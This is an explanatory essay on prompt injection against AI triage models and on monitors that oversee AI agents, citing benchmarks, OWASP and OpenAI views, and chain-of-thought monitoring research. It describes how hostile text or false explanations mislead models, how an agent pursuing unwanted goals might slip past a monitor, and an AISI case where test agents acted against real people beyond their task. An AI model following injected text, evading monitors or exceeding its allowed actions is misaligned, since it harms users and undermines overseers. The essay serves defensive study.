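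David C relays a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. A model reading a stranger's file would then have no more power than the stranger, and could not send emails or change security settings. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop a triage model from closing alerts, because no company would let a stranger do that. Most teams will want an exception, since they buy the tool largely to close alerts, and a deterministic policy can keep that exception narrow.

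Taking away tools can also reduce accuracy. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 missed fewer attacks when it could search for more evidence. A reasonable compromise is to let the model search the company's records but not change them.

### Can better training solve prompt injection?

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the text only as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whoever wrote it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that people with few privileges may always be able to trick it into misusing its own privileges.

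David C recommends limiting the damage with safeguards that do not rely on a language model, and distrusting any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He is also wary of blocking known phrases, since attackers can reword them endlessly. SQL injection is a discouraging precedent. The attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare.

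The industry mostly agrees that a complete fix for prompt injection is unlikely. OpenAI, which sells the agents at risk, wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OWASP tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences. Coker adds that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if experts were overrating the threat.

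The more optimistic view is that training will make successful attacks too rare to matter for most purposes. Benchmark results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) support this view. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw assistant running on Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, though it says using one will not always be practical or affordable.

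Schneier nevertheless calls prevention impossible in the general case. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim is about a different kind of attack, and that future models could be designed to separate trusted from untrusted text. The reader has a point, because David C's argument is also about how current models work and does not prove that every possible model would have the same weakness.

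But progress has been uneven. On the benchmark Schneier reports, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, barely less than the 20.8% against its predecessor. They succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna, another GPT-5.6 model. A security team that chooses its model by price may get far less protection than the best-scoring models provide.

Willison (2025) argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough, since parameterised queries work every time if programmers apply them correctly. That standard is right for an agent that can do irreversible damage, and Willison would not deploy such an agent even after the email challenge. It is less suitable for triage, where no detector has ever caught everything. If a model already misses 10% of attacks for ordinary reasons, a prompt injection that works 0.2% of the time raises the miss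 rate only to about 10.2%.

But the benchmark and the email challenge tested whether hostile text could make an assistant do something its user didn't want, not whether a model would accept a false account of what a file or a person had done. Canale's adaptive attacker, which succeeded 17% of the time against Gemini 4, is a closer match to triage. Better training may well defeat malicious instructions, but false explanations will be harder to eliminate because a model has to rely on some of what it reads to be useful. Fixed rules are therefore worth keeping even if the optimists are mostly right, especially since the rules added few false positives in Canale's full pipeline.

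### Monitors that watch AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that the monitors AI developers use on their own agents can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review when something looks wrong. Such monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents working inside AI companies, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

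The comparison with malware holds where the monitor reads material shaped by the agent it is checking. An agent writes its own commands and code, and often an explanation of them, just as a malware author writes the comments in a file. The monitor should therefore check explanations against records that the agent cannot edit, and a company should pause the agent if the monitor refuses or fails. Pausing is more disruptive here than in triage because it interrupts work that is usually legitimate.

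The adversary is harder to identify in AI oversight than in malware triage, where a human attacker wrote the sample. A misbehaving agent may have made a mistake or followed hostile text from outside, or it may itself be pursuing something its developers don't want. In that last case, it can respond to what happens during the task, and it may be as capable as the monitor. Developers often build monitors from their own models, so the monitor and the agent may share blind spots. Using another company's model might reduce this problem, but it could mean sharing confidential work with a competitor.

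There is also no criminal market for helping an agent get past its own developer's monitor. In the work-averse model, the attacker weighs costs against income, and the historical lags reflect the time methods took to spread between attackers. If training gives a model a harmful tendency, every copy could have it on the day of release, and the four stages from first attempt to routine use might happen at once. The antivirus record is still useful when outsiders plant hostile text for an agent to read, since they have the usual motives and can copy each other.

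The most hopeful difference is that AI developers control both the monitor and the agent it watches. An antivirus company could not question a virus or retrain its author, but an AI developer can do something close to both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor was better at watching a strong agent when the monitor had more computing time, and better still when it could also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out before acting. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped. So did replacing the agent with a smaller model that reasoned for longer, though this took more computing in total.

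Retraining can backfire, however. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent's reasoning alongside other methods, but warn that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make it less useful. One such choice is to train the reasoning itself. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes that supervising a model's reasoning step by step might improve safety while making the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. Early virus scanners created a similar problem when they removed the copies they could recognise and left the others to multiply. If a developer trains away only the misbehaviour that a monitor catches, the misbehaviour that remains will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

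Removing an agent's abilities avoids this problem because it works whatever the agent's motives are. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes made after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what the task allowed. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened the agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring. With less access, an agent can do less harm even if the monitor misjudges it. The restrictions also make the tests less realistic, because AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker.
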